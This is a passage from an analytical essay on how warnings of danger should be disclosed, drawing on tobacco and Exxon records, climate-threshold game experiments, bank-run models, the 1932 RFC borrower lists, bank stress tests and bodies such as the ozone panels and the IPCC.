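Supporters of openness reply that the tobacco companies kept the best evidence closed while they argued in public. The companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they issued the Frank Statement. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote a memo on the damage a coming government report might do to the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as a sign that senior executives already knew the dangers. The Surgeon General released the report to more than 200 journalists on 11 January 1964, according to *Blowing Smoke* from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. The appeals court, quoted by The Washington Times (2009), found that while the companies were sowing doubt they "internally acknowledged as fact that smoking causes disease".

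On this view, the public never had an open debate. It heard one side's doubts without seeing that side's data or private conclusions, and often without knowing who its funders were. The companies could hardly have kept calling the question unsettled if their files had been public.

The reply is persuasive where the companies knew the most. The trial court found that they understood how toxic and addictive cigarettes were better than regulators and health authorities did. They also knew for decades that "low tar" cigarettes were not meaningfully safer. A smoker who switched to a light brand instead of quitting had no good way to find this out.

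This argument is less persuasive for lung cancer. Medical journals published the main studies from 1950, and the US government endorsed their conclusion in 1964, yet the tobacco companies kept claiming for decades afterwards that the question was open. Newspaper readers also knew that the companies had issued the Frank Statement. Some of the delay must therefore have come from people preferring to believe doubts they could have checked, and releasing the companies' files earlier would have prevented only part of the delay.

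But less publicity would not necessarily have helped. The independent studies were the one warning the companies could not control. If doctors had taken their findings privately to officials, the companies would have lobbied the same officials with bigger budgets and better data, and no outsider could have contradicted their claims.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Oil companies' files raise the same question about climate change. In 2015 journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned its executives about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been.

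Supran and colleagues reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dated from 1977 to 2003, gave a forecast of global temperature and the carbon dioxide levels it assumed. The twelve contained 16 projections, 12 of them from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics. The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures measured from its publication up to 2019. They counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the difference between the two trends was within statistical uncertainty.

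Ten of the 16 projections passed. Some documents gave high, middle and low scenarios in one graph, so Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table once, and 10 of 12 passed. The two counts give their headline range of 63 to 83%. Of the six projections that failed, two forecast too much warming and four too little. A temperature forecast can also be wrong because people burn more or less fuel than expected, so the team also tested how much warming each model produced for a given heating effect. Three-quarters passed this test under either count.

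The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. The team also scored each projection's skill, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures will not change. The company's own models averaged 72%, while the forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66%.

Wide uncertainty bars made the test easier to pass. Only three of the 12 graphs and tables had no bars, and those three included both that failed the first test. Supran and Oreskes also have a stake in the subject. The paper discloses that both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell fossil-fuel shares. But climate scientists use the same method to grade academic models, and a critic can rerun it.

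In public, ExxonMobil expressed more doubt than its scientists' predictions supported. In a 2000 report, the company wrote that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. Its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, so the statement might just be read as caution at the time. In 2013, eight years after that range ended, the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, still cited uncertainty about "what the principal drivers of climate change are".

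In the case of climate science, secrecy probably added little to the delay. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could read. Academic and government scientists published projections between 1970 and 2007 that, on average, matched Exxon's within the margin of error, so legislators could get a good forecast without the company.

Outsiders could not see that the company's own staff agreed with the forecasts. A 1982 briefing with one of the better projections was labeled "proprietary information for authorized company use only". Legislators who had seen it would have had good reason to discount the company's later claims of uncertainty. Disclosure would have weakened the denial, but nobody has shown how many years sooner action would have come.

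Governments were also slow to act on climate change after publicly accepting the warning, a delay that had little to do with who held the data. In 1992 they adopted a convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 they named a limit of 2°C. They then pledged cuts too small to stay within it.

### Games with a shared loss

A smoker who quits alone gets most of the benefit, but a country that cuts its emissions alone pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested in a laboratory whether fear of a common disaster can get people to cooperate despite this problem, and how much it matters that they know where the danger begins.

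Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 they could not spend. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every player, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

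Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

In the simplest version, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. Each player went home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, which kept the group safe, and with €16 if nobody bought any. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one player gave far less than promised.

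In a second version the threshold was still 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided the loss. In a third, the loss was fixed but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had paid. Nine of the ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, seven groups had no chance, and the best chance among the other three was 20%.

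Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips, compared with 152 in the simplest version. However, they bought an average of 77 chips, compared with 151.

The arithmetic explains why. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide. Inside that range, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer, and the chip also pays the buyer €0.05. A dear chip costs €1, so buying one makes sense for the buyer only if

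15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1, which means that *R* can be at most about 15.8.

With a range of 100, an expensive chip is worth only €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips. Each member, however, does better by leaving the buying to others. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group has 149 chips, the next chip saves its buyer €15.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether behaviour changes at that dividing line. They used the same game, with ten groups of ten players for each of five ranges.

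| Where the threshold could lie | Worth of one more dear chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

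The results in the first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they should not count as a replication. The middle rows are new. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough that no groups succeeded, and promises lost much of their value at the same point.

Real warnings improve over time, and governments can watch one another and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, built both features into a ten-round game. They put 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six and gave each player $40. In each round, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

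Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range unexpectedly learned that it had narrowed, either to between $84 and $156 or to between $108 and $132.

Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that didn't know it and received no warning. The chance was 38% with the weaker warning and 61% with the sharper one. Groups given the sharper warning also paid in significantly more during the second half of the game than groups without a warning. But there were only ten groups of each kind, and the gap between 42% and 61% could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.16). Even with the sharper warning, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 needed to guarantee avoiding the loss, although this took only $22 from each player.

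Uncertainty did less harm here than in the one-shot games, perhaps because players could see what others had contributed and respond. The sharper warning also helped less than narrow uncertainty had in the one-shot game, which may be because it came when a group had only five rounds left to catch up.

### Narrowing uncertainty and displaying it

The players in these games had ample common knowledge. They had read the same instructions, knew the danger was real, and could see each other's pledges. Most groups with a vague threshold still failed, like Hume's two farmers, because each player gained by leaving the cost to others.

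Debate can change this if it narrows the uncertainty enough. Cutting the range from $240 to $72 did not detectably help the Australian groups. The subject of the debate also matters. The German groups coped well without knowing how large the loss would be, so scientists can probably argue in public about how bad a disaster would be without doing much harm to cooperation. Disagreement about where the danger begins seems to do more harm.

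The games provide less evidence about manufactured doubt. No player profited from the disaster, and the experimenters gave everyone an honest range, so nobody had to decide which expert to believe. Ten students playing for about €30 cannot represent nearly 200 governments. Tobacco and oil companies also cast doubt on whether there was a danger at all. Hurlstone and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, people facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than people facing none. A campaign that persuades the public that no threshold exists may therefore do more harm than disagreement among scientists about where it lies.

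For climate change, more research may not narrow the range in time. Barrett and Dannenberg think much of the uncertainty about climate thresholds cannot be removed, and Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the surest way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it. Both teams recommend changing the incentives directly, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out of a treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did. If a country is better off joining whenever others join, governments can act without first settling where the danger begins.

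Outsiders can sometimes judge whether a public dispute is likely to reduce uncertainty by checking whether each side has said what finding would change its mind. DuPont did so in 1975, and a panel produced that finding thirteen years later. The tobacco companies asked for more research for over forty years without ever saying what result would satisfy them.

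## The view that warnings belong with those who can act, and the case of banks

The tobacco companies asked for more research because delay let them go on selling cigarettes. Bank supervisors can offer a better reason for keeping a warning to themselves. A warning that a bank might fail can cause it to fail once depositors hear it, even if the warning was wrong, whereas news reports about smoking do not make it more dangerous.

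For banks, the people who can act on a warning are supervisors, who can make a bank raise more capital, and central banks, which can lend to it in an emergency. On this view, the public should hear the warning only once a backstop is ready. Governments that hide disease outbreaks sometimes cite the danger of panic too, but the argument is much stronger for banks because economists can show step by step how news alone can damage them.

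### How a rumour can empty a sound bank

A bank takes deposits that people can withdraw on any day and lends the money out for years, so it never has enough cash to repay everyone at once. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) showed why this arrangement is both useful and fragile. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) reduced the model to an example with a hundred depositors.

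Each of 100 depositors puts in $1. The bank lends out the $100, and each dollar of loans is worth $1 if the bank calls it in early and $2 if the bank waits. Exactly 25 depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Someone who made the loans directly would get $1 early or $2 after waiting. The bank's offer pays slightly less on average ($1.68 against $1.75), but cautious savers prefer it because it gives them more if they need their money early.

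If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank calls in $32 of loans to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives the 75 who waited $1.81 each. Now suppose that some of the 75 get nervous and withdraw as well. If a fraction *f* of all depositors leaves early, each person who waits receives

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*).

| Depositors who withdraw early | What each person who waits receives | Better choice for someone who could wait |
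|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | Wait |
| 50 | $1.44 | Wait |
| 56 | $1.29 | Wait, just |
| 57 | $1.26 | Withdraw |
| 70 | $0.69 | Withdraw |
| 79 or more | Nothing | Withdraw |

Setting the formula equal to $1.28 gives *f* = 0.5625, so a depositor who expects 57 or more of the hundred to withdraw early should do the same. If everyone expects a run, everyone is right to join it, and the bank fails even though its loans were sound.

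Calm is also stable, because a depositor who expects 27 early withdrawals should leave their money in. Only a large shift in expectations can therefore start a run. Diamond argues that such a shift requires something close to common knowledge, which nearly all depositors see and believe the others see. A newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could cause the shift even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they would expect others to act on it. He adds that a bank is wise to have a large lobby, since passers-by may mistake a queue in the street for a run.

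In the model, a bank can prevent runs by announcing that it will stop paying after the 25th withdrawal. Patient depositors then know that their $1.81 is safe. But a real bank cannot know exactly how many customers will need cash, so some who need it would be turned away. Deposit insurance avoids this. The government promises to pay every depositor in full however many withdraw, and the promise is credible because governments can raise taxes. If depositors believe it, nobody has a reason to run and the government may never have to pay.

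Most real runs are less arbitrary than this. Money & Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* says they start when something casts doubt on the value of a bank's assets. Calomiris and Mason, in *Fundamentals, Panics, and Bank Distress During the Depression*, found that the condition of American banks explained their risk of failure well for most of the Depression, except in early 1933, when the risk rose far more than their condition could explain. Warnings therefore seem to hurt mainly banks that are already in trouble. This weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't remove it, because a weak bank can often recover if it has time, which a run takes away.

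### Why a bank might need its secrets

In the run model, false stories do the harm, but Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2017) argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* that accurate information can do harm too. People use bank deposits as money, and this works only if everyone accepts a deposit at face value without looking into the loans behind it. Shares are easy to sell, but sellers can't be sure of the price, because it moves with what experts learn about each company.

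An example with invented numbers fits their assumptions. Ann has $10 and will need $6 of it next year. A firm needs $6 now for a project that has an 80% chance of paying $10 in two years and otherwise pays nothing. If Ann funds the project in return for shares, she has $4 left and will be $2 short next year unless she can sell some of them. Bob arrives next year with $10 to invest, and by then he can work out from the firm's files whether the project will fail. He buys Ann's shares if it will succeed, but if it will fail, they are worthless and Ann is left $2 short.

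A bank can help by keeping the files to itself. Ann deposits her $10 now, and Bob deposits his next year without knowing how the project is going. The bank pays Ann $6 next year whatever happens, which leaves it with $8. If the project fails, Bob gets the $8. If it succeeds, Bob gets $10.50, Ann gets another $5, and the firm keeps what is left. Each deposit therefore returns $10 on average.

The arrangement depends on Bob's ignorance, since he would refuse to deposit if he knew that the project was failing. Investigating gives him a one-in-five chance of avoiding a $2 loss, so he will investigate only if it costs less than $0.40. A bank whose loans are cheap to investigate has to promise less cash or lend less.

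Dang and colleagues see the same logic in the secrecy of bank examinations, and in officials' care to hide the names of banks that took emergency loans during the 2008 crisis. They say they do not model bank runs or bankers who misuse deposits. They also assume that the bank cannot interpret the details it is hiding. This assumption makes secrecy look less harmful than it is, because it means that nobody holding the files could have read a warning in them. Real bankers and supervisors sometimes can, and secrecy may then hide a loss that someone could have limited.

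### The published lists of 1932

In February 1932, the US government opened the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), an agency that lent to struggling banks. There was no federal deposit insurance, so people who heard that their bank had needed a loan had good reason to worry. The RFC guarded its borrowers' names so closely that it sent messages to banks in code.

That July, Congress required monthly reports on new borrowers. President Hoover planned to veto the bill until the Senate majority leader assured him that the names would not become public without Congress's approval. On 22 August the *New York Times* printed the first list anyway. James Butkiewicz, an economist at the University of Delaware, writes that the Speaker of the House, John Nance Garner, ordered the publication. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017), in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, write that the clerk of the House,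 South Trimble, released the names on his own initiative.

The first list named every bank whose loan the RFC approved between 21 and 31 July, and left out banks whose loans it had approved earlier. Because nobody picked out the weakest banks, economists can compare named and unnamed borrowers more safely than usual. In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), Sriya Anbil found that depositors withdrew more money from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. Vossmeyer's *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (2016) cites an earlier draft of Anbil's work that put the loss at 5 to 7% of the ratio of deposits to assets.

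The published version of *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) concludes that an emergency lender should never reveal its borrowers. The 2017 abstract also reported that the stigma faded for banks on the early lists once later lists named others, but the 2018 abstract omits this finding. If the finding holds, naming a few banks may do more harm than naming many.

Publication also kept banks away from the RFC. Vossmeyer counted applications from five states and found that first-time applicants fell from an average of 3.45 banks a day before the first list to 0.60 a day from then until federal deposit insurance began. Total requests hardly fell, probably because banks already named in the newspapers had less to lose by applying again. Some of the drop in new applicants might have happened without the lists, since the banks most eager for loans would have applied in the first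 six months, but that does not easily explain the sharp fall in late August.

The named banks then cut back. Anbil and Vossmeyer compared them with banks in the same part of the South that had borrowed confidentially from the Federal Reserve's discount window. The named banks' loan portfolios shrank by 15.3 percentage points relative to these banks, and their bond holdings by 9.8 points. The sample included only 55 named banks, so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019) also report, in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, that after the lists came out only weaker banks went on using the RFC, while the discount window attracted stronger ones. Depositors could learn fairly little about a bank from an RFC loan before August 1932, but once the stronger banks had left, such a loan was a sign of a weak bank.

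Not everyone agrees that publication did harm. Vossmeyer notes that the economist Joseph Mason, using data on Federal Reserve member banks, found positive effects. She also found that after federal deposit insurance began, new applications doubled to 1.23 a day, and thinks banks could put up with the stigma because their depositors were safe. Deposit insurance seems to have repaired some of the damage from publicity.

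Banks still pay to avoid looking weak. Research that Vossmeyer cites found that during the 2007–2008 crisis banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to avoid borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window. According to Hal Scott's *Statement on Stigma and the Discount Window*, the same happened after the bank failures of 2023. In the following year, banks with under $50 billion in assets paid more than the Federal Reserve's own lending rate on 48.6% of their overnight loans from other institutions, compared with 1.6% for banks of all sizes. The Federal Reserve's two-year delay in naming borrowers has evidently not removed the stigma.

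### Northern Rock and the news of its rescue

Northern Rock was a British bank that made around a fifth of the country's new mortgage loans. Danielsson (2026), in *Bank Runs and Deposit Insurance*, gives a simplified example of its business. The bank borrowed £100 million from financial markets for three months, used it to make 1,000 mortgages, sold the mortgages to investors, and repaid the loan with the proceeds. This worked only as long as investors kept buying mortgages and lenders kept lending.

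Wholesale lenders stopped funding Northern Rock in August 2007. The Bank of England agreed to lend to it, and on the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Queues formed outside its branches the next morning, and television showed them to customers who had not yet thought of withdrawing. British deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so customers with larger savings had good reason to join. Four days after the BBC's report, the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed the bank's deposits, and the queues soon ended.

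Supporters of confidentiality draw a reasonable lesson from this. News that Northern Rock was receiving help started the run, because it frightened people to learn that the bank needed it. But secrecy would not have saved the bank's business. Hyun Song Shin, an economist who studied the episode, pointed out that its lenders in the financial markets had already left. The ordinary savers, whom the authorities had not told, were the last to run.

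A year later, in the autumn of 2008, the Bank of England secretly lent up to £61.6 billion to two much larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland. It did not tell the public until November 2009, and depositors did not queue to withdraw their money. The government had also publicly put capital into both banks, so secrecy does not fully explain the calm, but depositors would probably not have ignored loans of that size had they known. This is one of the few successful uses of secrecy that later became public.

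### Stress tests and the money behind them

In 2009 American officials did almost the opposite and published the weaknesses of named banks during a crisis. They ran a stress test to estimate how much each bank would lose in a deep recession and whether it had enough capital to survive. In May the Federal Reserve released the results for the 19 largest bank holding companies. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in all, of which Bank of America needed almost $34 billion. No run followed, and Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) write in *Runs versus Lemons* that most observers think the test reduced uncertainty and helped restore confidence.

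European supervisors ran their own test from May to October 2009 but announced only totals, so investors could not use the results to judge which banks to trust. They published results for individual banks from a second test in 2010, but that test took little account of the risk that governments would not repay their bonds. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and within four months Ireland needed an international rescue, mostly because of its banks. Publishing the results of a weak test had not helped investors find the problem.

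Other differences may explain why the American test went better. American bank shares had already been rising for two months when the results came out, and the United States had one treasury where Europe had many. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues think the treasury explains the difference. American officials had promised public capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough from investors, and nearly all the banks that needed more capital raised it privately. European governments had no comparable backstop that investors trusted, so a rigorous test might have exposed problems they could not afford to fix.

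In their model, a government chooses how much a test of banks will reveal. If nobody can tell good banks from weak ones, lenders charge every bank a high rate, and good banks stop borrowing to make new loans. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the used-car market, where a buyer who cannot spot a bad car will not pay full price for a good one. But if the test reveals which banks are weak, depositors may run on them.

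Suppose 45 of 100 banks are good. Depositors run on any group of banks that look alike if fewer than 30% of the group are good. Good banks borrow and make new loans only if at least 60% of their group are good. These numbers are invented, but the choices below follow from the model.

| Test | What the public learns | Good banks that make new loans | Banks that suffer a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 100 banks look alike, and 45% are good | 0 of 45 | 0 |
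| Gentle | 50 banks pass, of which 60% are good; 50 do worse, of which 30% are good | 30 of 45 | 0 |
| Tough | 75 banks pass, of which 60% are good; the other 25 are all weak | 45 of 45 | 25, or none if the government guarantees their deposits |

The tough test gets 15 more good banks lending than the gentle test, but it also causes 25 more runs. A government that can afford to guarantee deposits at those 25 banks should probably choose the tough test, while one that cannot may do better with the gentle test or none. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues prove that, other things equal, a government with stronger finances reveals more.

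Even the tough test lets 30 weak banks pass. Naming them would start more runs without getting any more good banks to lend, so the best test in the model never identifies every weak bank. This is a problem for the case for publishing all the data, at least where the news itself can cause harm.

Openness can also be cheaper. A government that is afraid to test its banks may have to subsidise credit for all of them to keep loans flowing. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues find that when governments don't know how many of their banks are weak and want to avoid a very bad outcome, those with weaker finances can end up spending more on average than those with stronger finances. They call this the paradox of fiscal capacity.

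They also suggest that a government that wants bad results to stay private should not run the test, since results are hard to conceal. Officials who lack the money to deal with bad results therefore have a reason not to test, so a missing backstop can lengthen the detection lag as well as the disclosure lag. In 2014, after European countries had set up a rescue fund and the European Central Bank had promised to support governments' bonds if necessary, the central bank reviewed the banks' assets much more rigorously than before. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues judge that this review was probably comparable to the American tests.

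Their model assumes that the government and investors know equally much about the state of the banking system as a whole, so investors never have to wonder what officials are hiding. They cite work by Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta in which the government knows more than investors and reveals less when times are bad. Investors expect this and treat silence as bad news, so a policy of confidentiality may fail to keep them calm.

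### What else disclosure costs, and when to require it

Publishing a bank's stress test result can do harm even if it doesn't cause a run. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra reviewed the possible harms in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014). Banks lend to one another partly to share risks, and may stop once everybody knows who is likely to lose. Managers may make the next result look good in ways that weaken the bank in the long run. Investors may overreact to a public number because each expects the others to react, as in a run. They may also stop doing their own research, so supervisors learn less from market prices. Goldstein and Sapra still favour disclosure because they think it makes the financial system more stable.

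In *Mandatory Disclosure and Financial Contagion* (2015), Fernando Alvarez and Gadi Barlevy asked when governments should force banks to disclose their finances. In their model, everyone knows that some banks have made losses but nobody knows which. Banks owe one another money, so a bank with no losses may still be in danger if its debtors have them. It gains little by disclosing its finances, because investors would still not know whether its debtors could pay. Every bank may then keep quiet, and investors may refuse to lend to any of them. If losses spread easily between banks, a rule that makes all of them disclose at once can restart investment. If losses don't spread, a mandatory rule brings no benefit even when lending has stopped.

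This fits the American test, which covered all the largest banks at once during a crisis, when they were heavily exposed to one another. It may also explain why the 1932 lists did harm. They named only some borrowers, and readers could not tell whether an unnamed bank was safer.

The Becker Friedman Institute's *Banking on Trust* (2024) summarises a study of what happened when India's bank supervisor disclosed its action against particular banks. Depositors withdrew money and moved some of it to smaller, government-owned regional banks. Night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity, fell significantly in towns and villages that were more exposed to the offending banks. The study concludes that depositors' reactions depend heavily on how much they trust public institutions. A regulator that people trust can probably publish more without causing a run.

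### When the people who can act misread the warning

The argument for confidentiality assumes that insiders will understand the warning and use the time that secrecy gives them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is supposed to watch the world economy for danger, and it talks privately with finance ministries and central banks. In 2011, its Independent Evaluation Office published a report on the Fund's performance from 2004 to 2007, just before the financial crisis.

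The evaluators found that the IMF had given few clear warnings and had mostly conveyed optimism. It had praised American and British financial practices that later proved dangerous. The evaluators blamed groupthink, a belief that a large crisis in rich countries was unlikely, and an internal culture that discouraged dissent. Some staff feared that disagreeing strongly would damage their careers. The Fund also lacked some data, but the evaluators found that staff had overlooked or misread data they did have.

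This is a serious problem for anyone who would leave warnings to a small expert group. Its members tend to have similar training and to depend on the people they are judging, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't correct them. But openness might not have done better here. Much of the evidence about house prices and mortgage lending was public, and most outside economists missed the danger too. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned in a public speech in 2005 that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. The evaluators found that his warning had little influence on the Fund's work.

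Insiders who understand a danger may also have to deny it in public. The R Street Institute's *Do you believe central bank assurances?* argues that governments must call the banks safe however bad things are, so people learn nothing from their assurances. It quotes Jean-Claude Juncker, then head of the eurozone finance ministers: "When it becomes serious, you have to lie." In the summer of 2008 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, said he had no plans to put money into the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A month later he began a rescue that eventually cost $187 billion. Each reversal makes the next assurance harder to believe, even when it is true.

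The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank, in March 2023 provides evidence for both sides. The bank had bought long-dated bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the unrealised loss on the bonds it meant to keep was about $15 billion, nearly as much as its total equity. The figure was in its public accounts, but hardly anybody acted on it. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit.

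The run started when the bank made its weakness common knowledge before it had secured the money, which is what people who favour confidentiality warn against. Two days after the bank closed, regulators guaranteed all its deposits and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans on generous terms, which stopped the panic from spreading much further.

But supervisors had had closed evidence of the bank's problems for more than a year, and they had the power to act on it. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them. A public finding might have started a run, but it would also have put pressure on supervisors and the bank's managers much earlier, when the losses were smaller.

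The stress test would probably not have revealed the problem either. Silicon Valley Bank was not in the 2022 test, and the test's recession scenario assumed very low short-term interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models behind its tests and invite comments on the models and scenarios. Outsiders could then point out a missing danger such as rising rates. Michael Barr, the governor who had led the 2023 review, voted against the proposal, arguing that it would weaken the tests because banks that know the models can adjust their balance sheets to suit the models. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep the capital requirements based on the tests unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models.

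## The view that a trusted assessor should see the evidence and publish a verdict

Bank stress tests are a compromise between publishing all the evidence and telling only the people who can act on it. People who favour a trusted assessor would use the same approach well beyond banking. Most would also want an assessor more independent than a bank supervisor, which may expose its own earlier mistakes by publishing a verdict.

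### What an assessor offers and what it needs

A company that calls its product safe has an obvious motive to do so, as the tobacco companies did. Its critics may have no motive to mislead, but they can't see the company's files. An assessor who can see the files and has nothing to gain from the answer can settle a dispute that neither side could settle alone. The company may also be willing to show an assessor things it would never publish.

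A single public verdict also helps people act together. A report that forty governments receive on the same day comes much closer to common knowledge than private advice to each, and the governments don't each have to review the evidence themselves.

Requiring an assessor to report on fixed dates, whatever it has found, also largely avoids two problems. When an assessor speaks only if it is worried, any statement causes alarm, and if people suspect that it keeps quiet when worried, its silence causes alarm too.

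To do this work, an assessor needs:

- access to the evidence itself, and the power to ask for more, since the holder may have prepared a flattering summary;
- enough expertise to find a mistake in it;
- independence from the holder, and from anyone who would have to pay for the response;
- the right to publish without asking permission;
- the right to say what the holder kept back and what the assessor has itself left out, so that readers know how much the verdict covers.

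Few real bodies have all five. Three long-running ones show what happens when the arrangements differ.

| Body | Who supplies the evidence | Who can block or change a finding | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone assessment panels | Scientists, governments and industry | Governments set the questions but cannot edit the reports | Every four years, with yearly updates |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Scientists, through published research | Any government can hold up a sentence in the summary | Every five to nine years so far |
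| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers | Nobody, though workers can choose not to report | Continuously |

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026), a note by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, dates the panels' formal start to 1989. The three panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsor the scientific assessment. The panels have completed nine rounds of assessment and will finish the tenth at the end of 2026.

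The organisers of the 2026 scientific assessment circulated a discussion paper in 2024, and author teams began drafting early in 2025. According to a NOAA timetable, two rounds of outside review followed, and the authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. In July they met invited reviewers in Geneva to agree on the summary. Scientists therefore had final approval of the summary, whereas the IPCC leaves that to diplomats.

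The process takes more than two years. A study that missed the June deadline will probably have to wait for the assessment due in 2030, unless one of the panels' yearly progress reports covers it. This delay is tolerable for a slow harm, but a harm that doubles every six months grows 256-fold in four years. One option the Secretariat put to governments in July 2026 was to cut the progress reports to one every four years, although panel meetings used only 4 to 6% of the treaty's trust fund in each year from 2022 to 2025.

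Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, compared scientific advice under several environmental treaties. Ozone was the only global case in which governments' decisions followed the scientists' advice. Andresen and colleagues credit the ozone panels with helping governments tighten the rules, and doubt that governments could have designed the measures well without the panels.

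They also point to the treaty's other advantages, such as the small number of producers and the available substitutes. They conclude that the design of an advisory body matters but is "seldom decisive". As an example of the limits of advice, they cite the 1982 ban on commercial whaling, which governments adopted although their scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. They observe that governments allow scientists more autonomy where political conflict is mild. The ozone panels may therefore have their freedom partly because their problem is easy, in which case copying their design would help less with a hard one.

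The panels also have no instruments of their own, so their assessments depend on other people's data. Countries report their emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty now covers, but the reports do not match measurements of the air. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, governments encouraged one another to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on air measurements. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had reported a WMO warning in September that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing.

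Expertise can also make assessors less independent, because the people who know most about replacing a refrigerant often work in the industry that uses it. In 2025 the treaty's refrigeration committee met free of charge at Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling equipment, and then as a guest of Midea, a Chinese appliance company. The sums were small, and there is no sign that the hosts influenced the committee's findings.

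### The IPCC and its line-by-line summary

The IPCC, which the WMO and UNEP founded in 1988, also relies on scientists to write its reports. The latest full assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to make sure that changes stay consistent with the science (IPCC, 2024). They accept the full report as a whole, without going through its wording. After that, the authors may still alter the full report where it does not match the summary, but only if they have agreed that the summary's negotiated text is sound.

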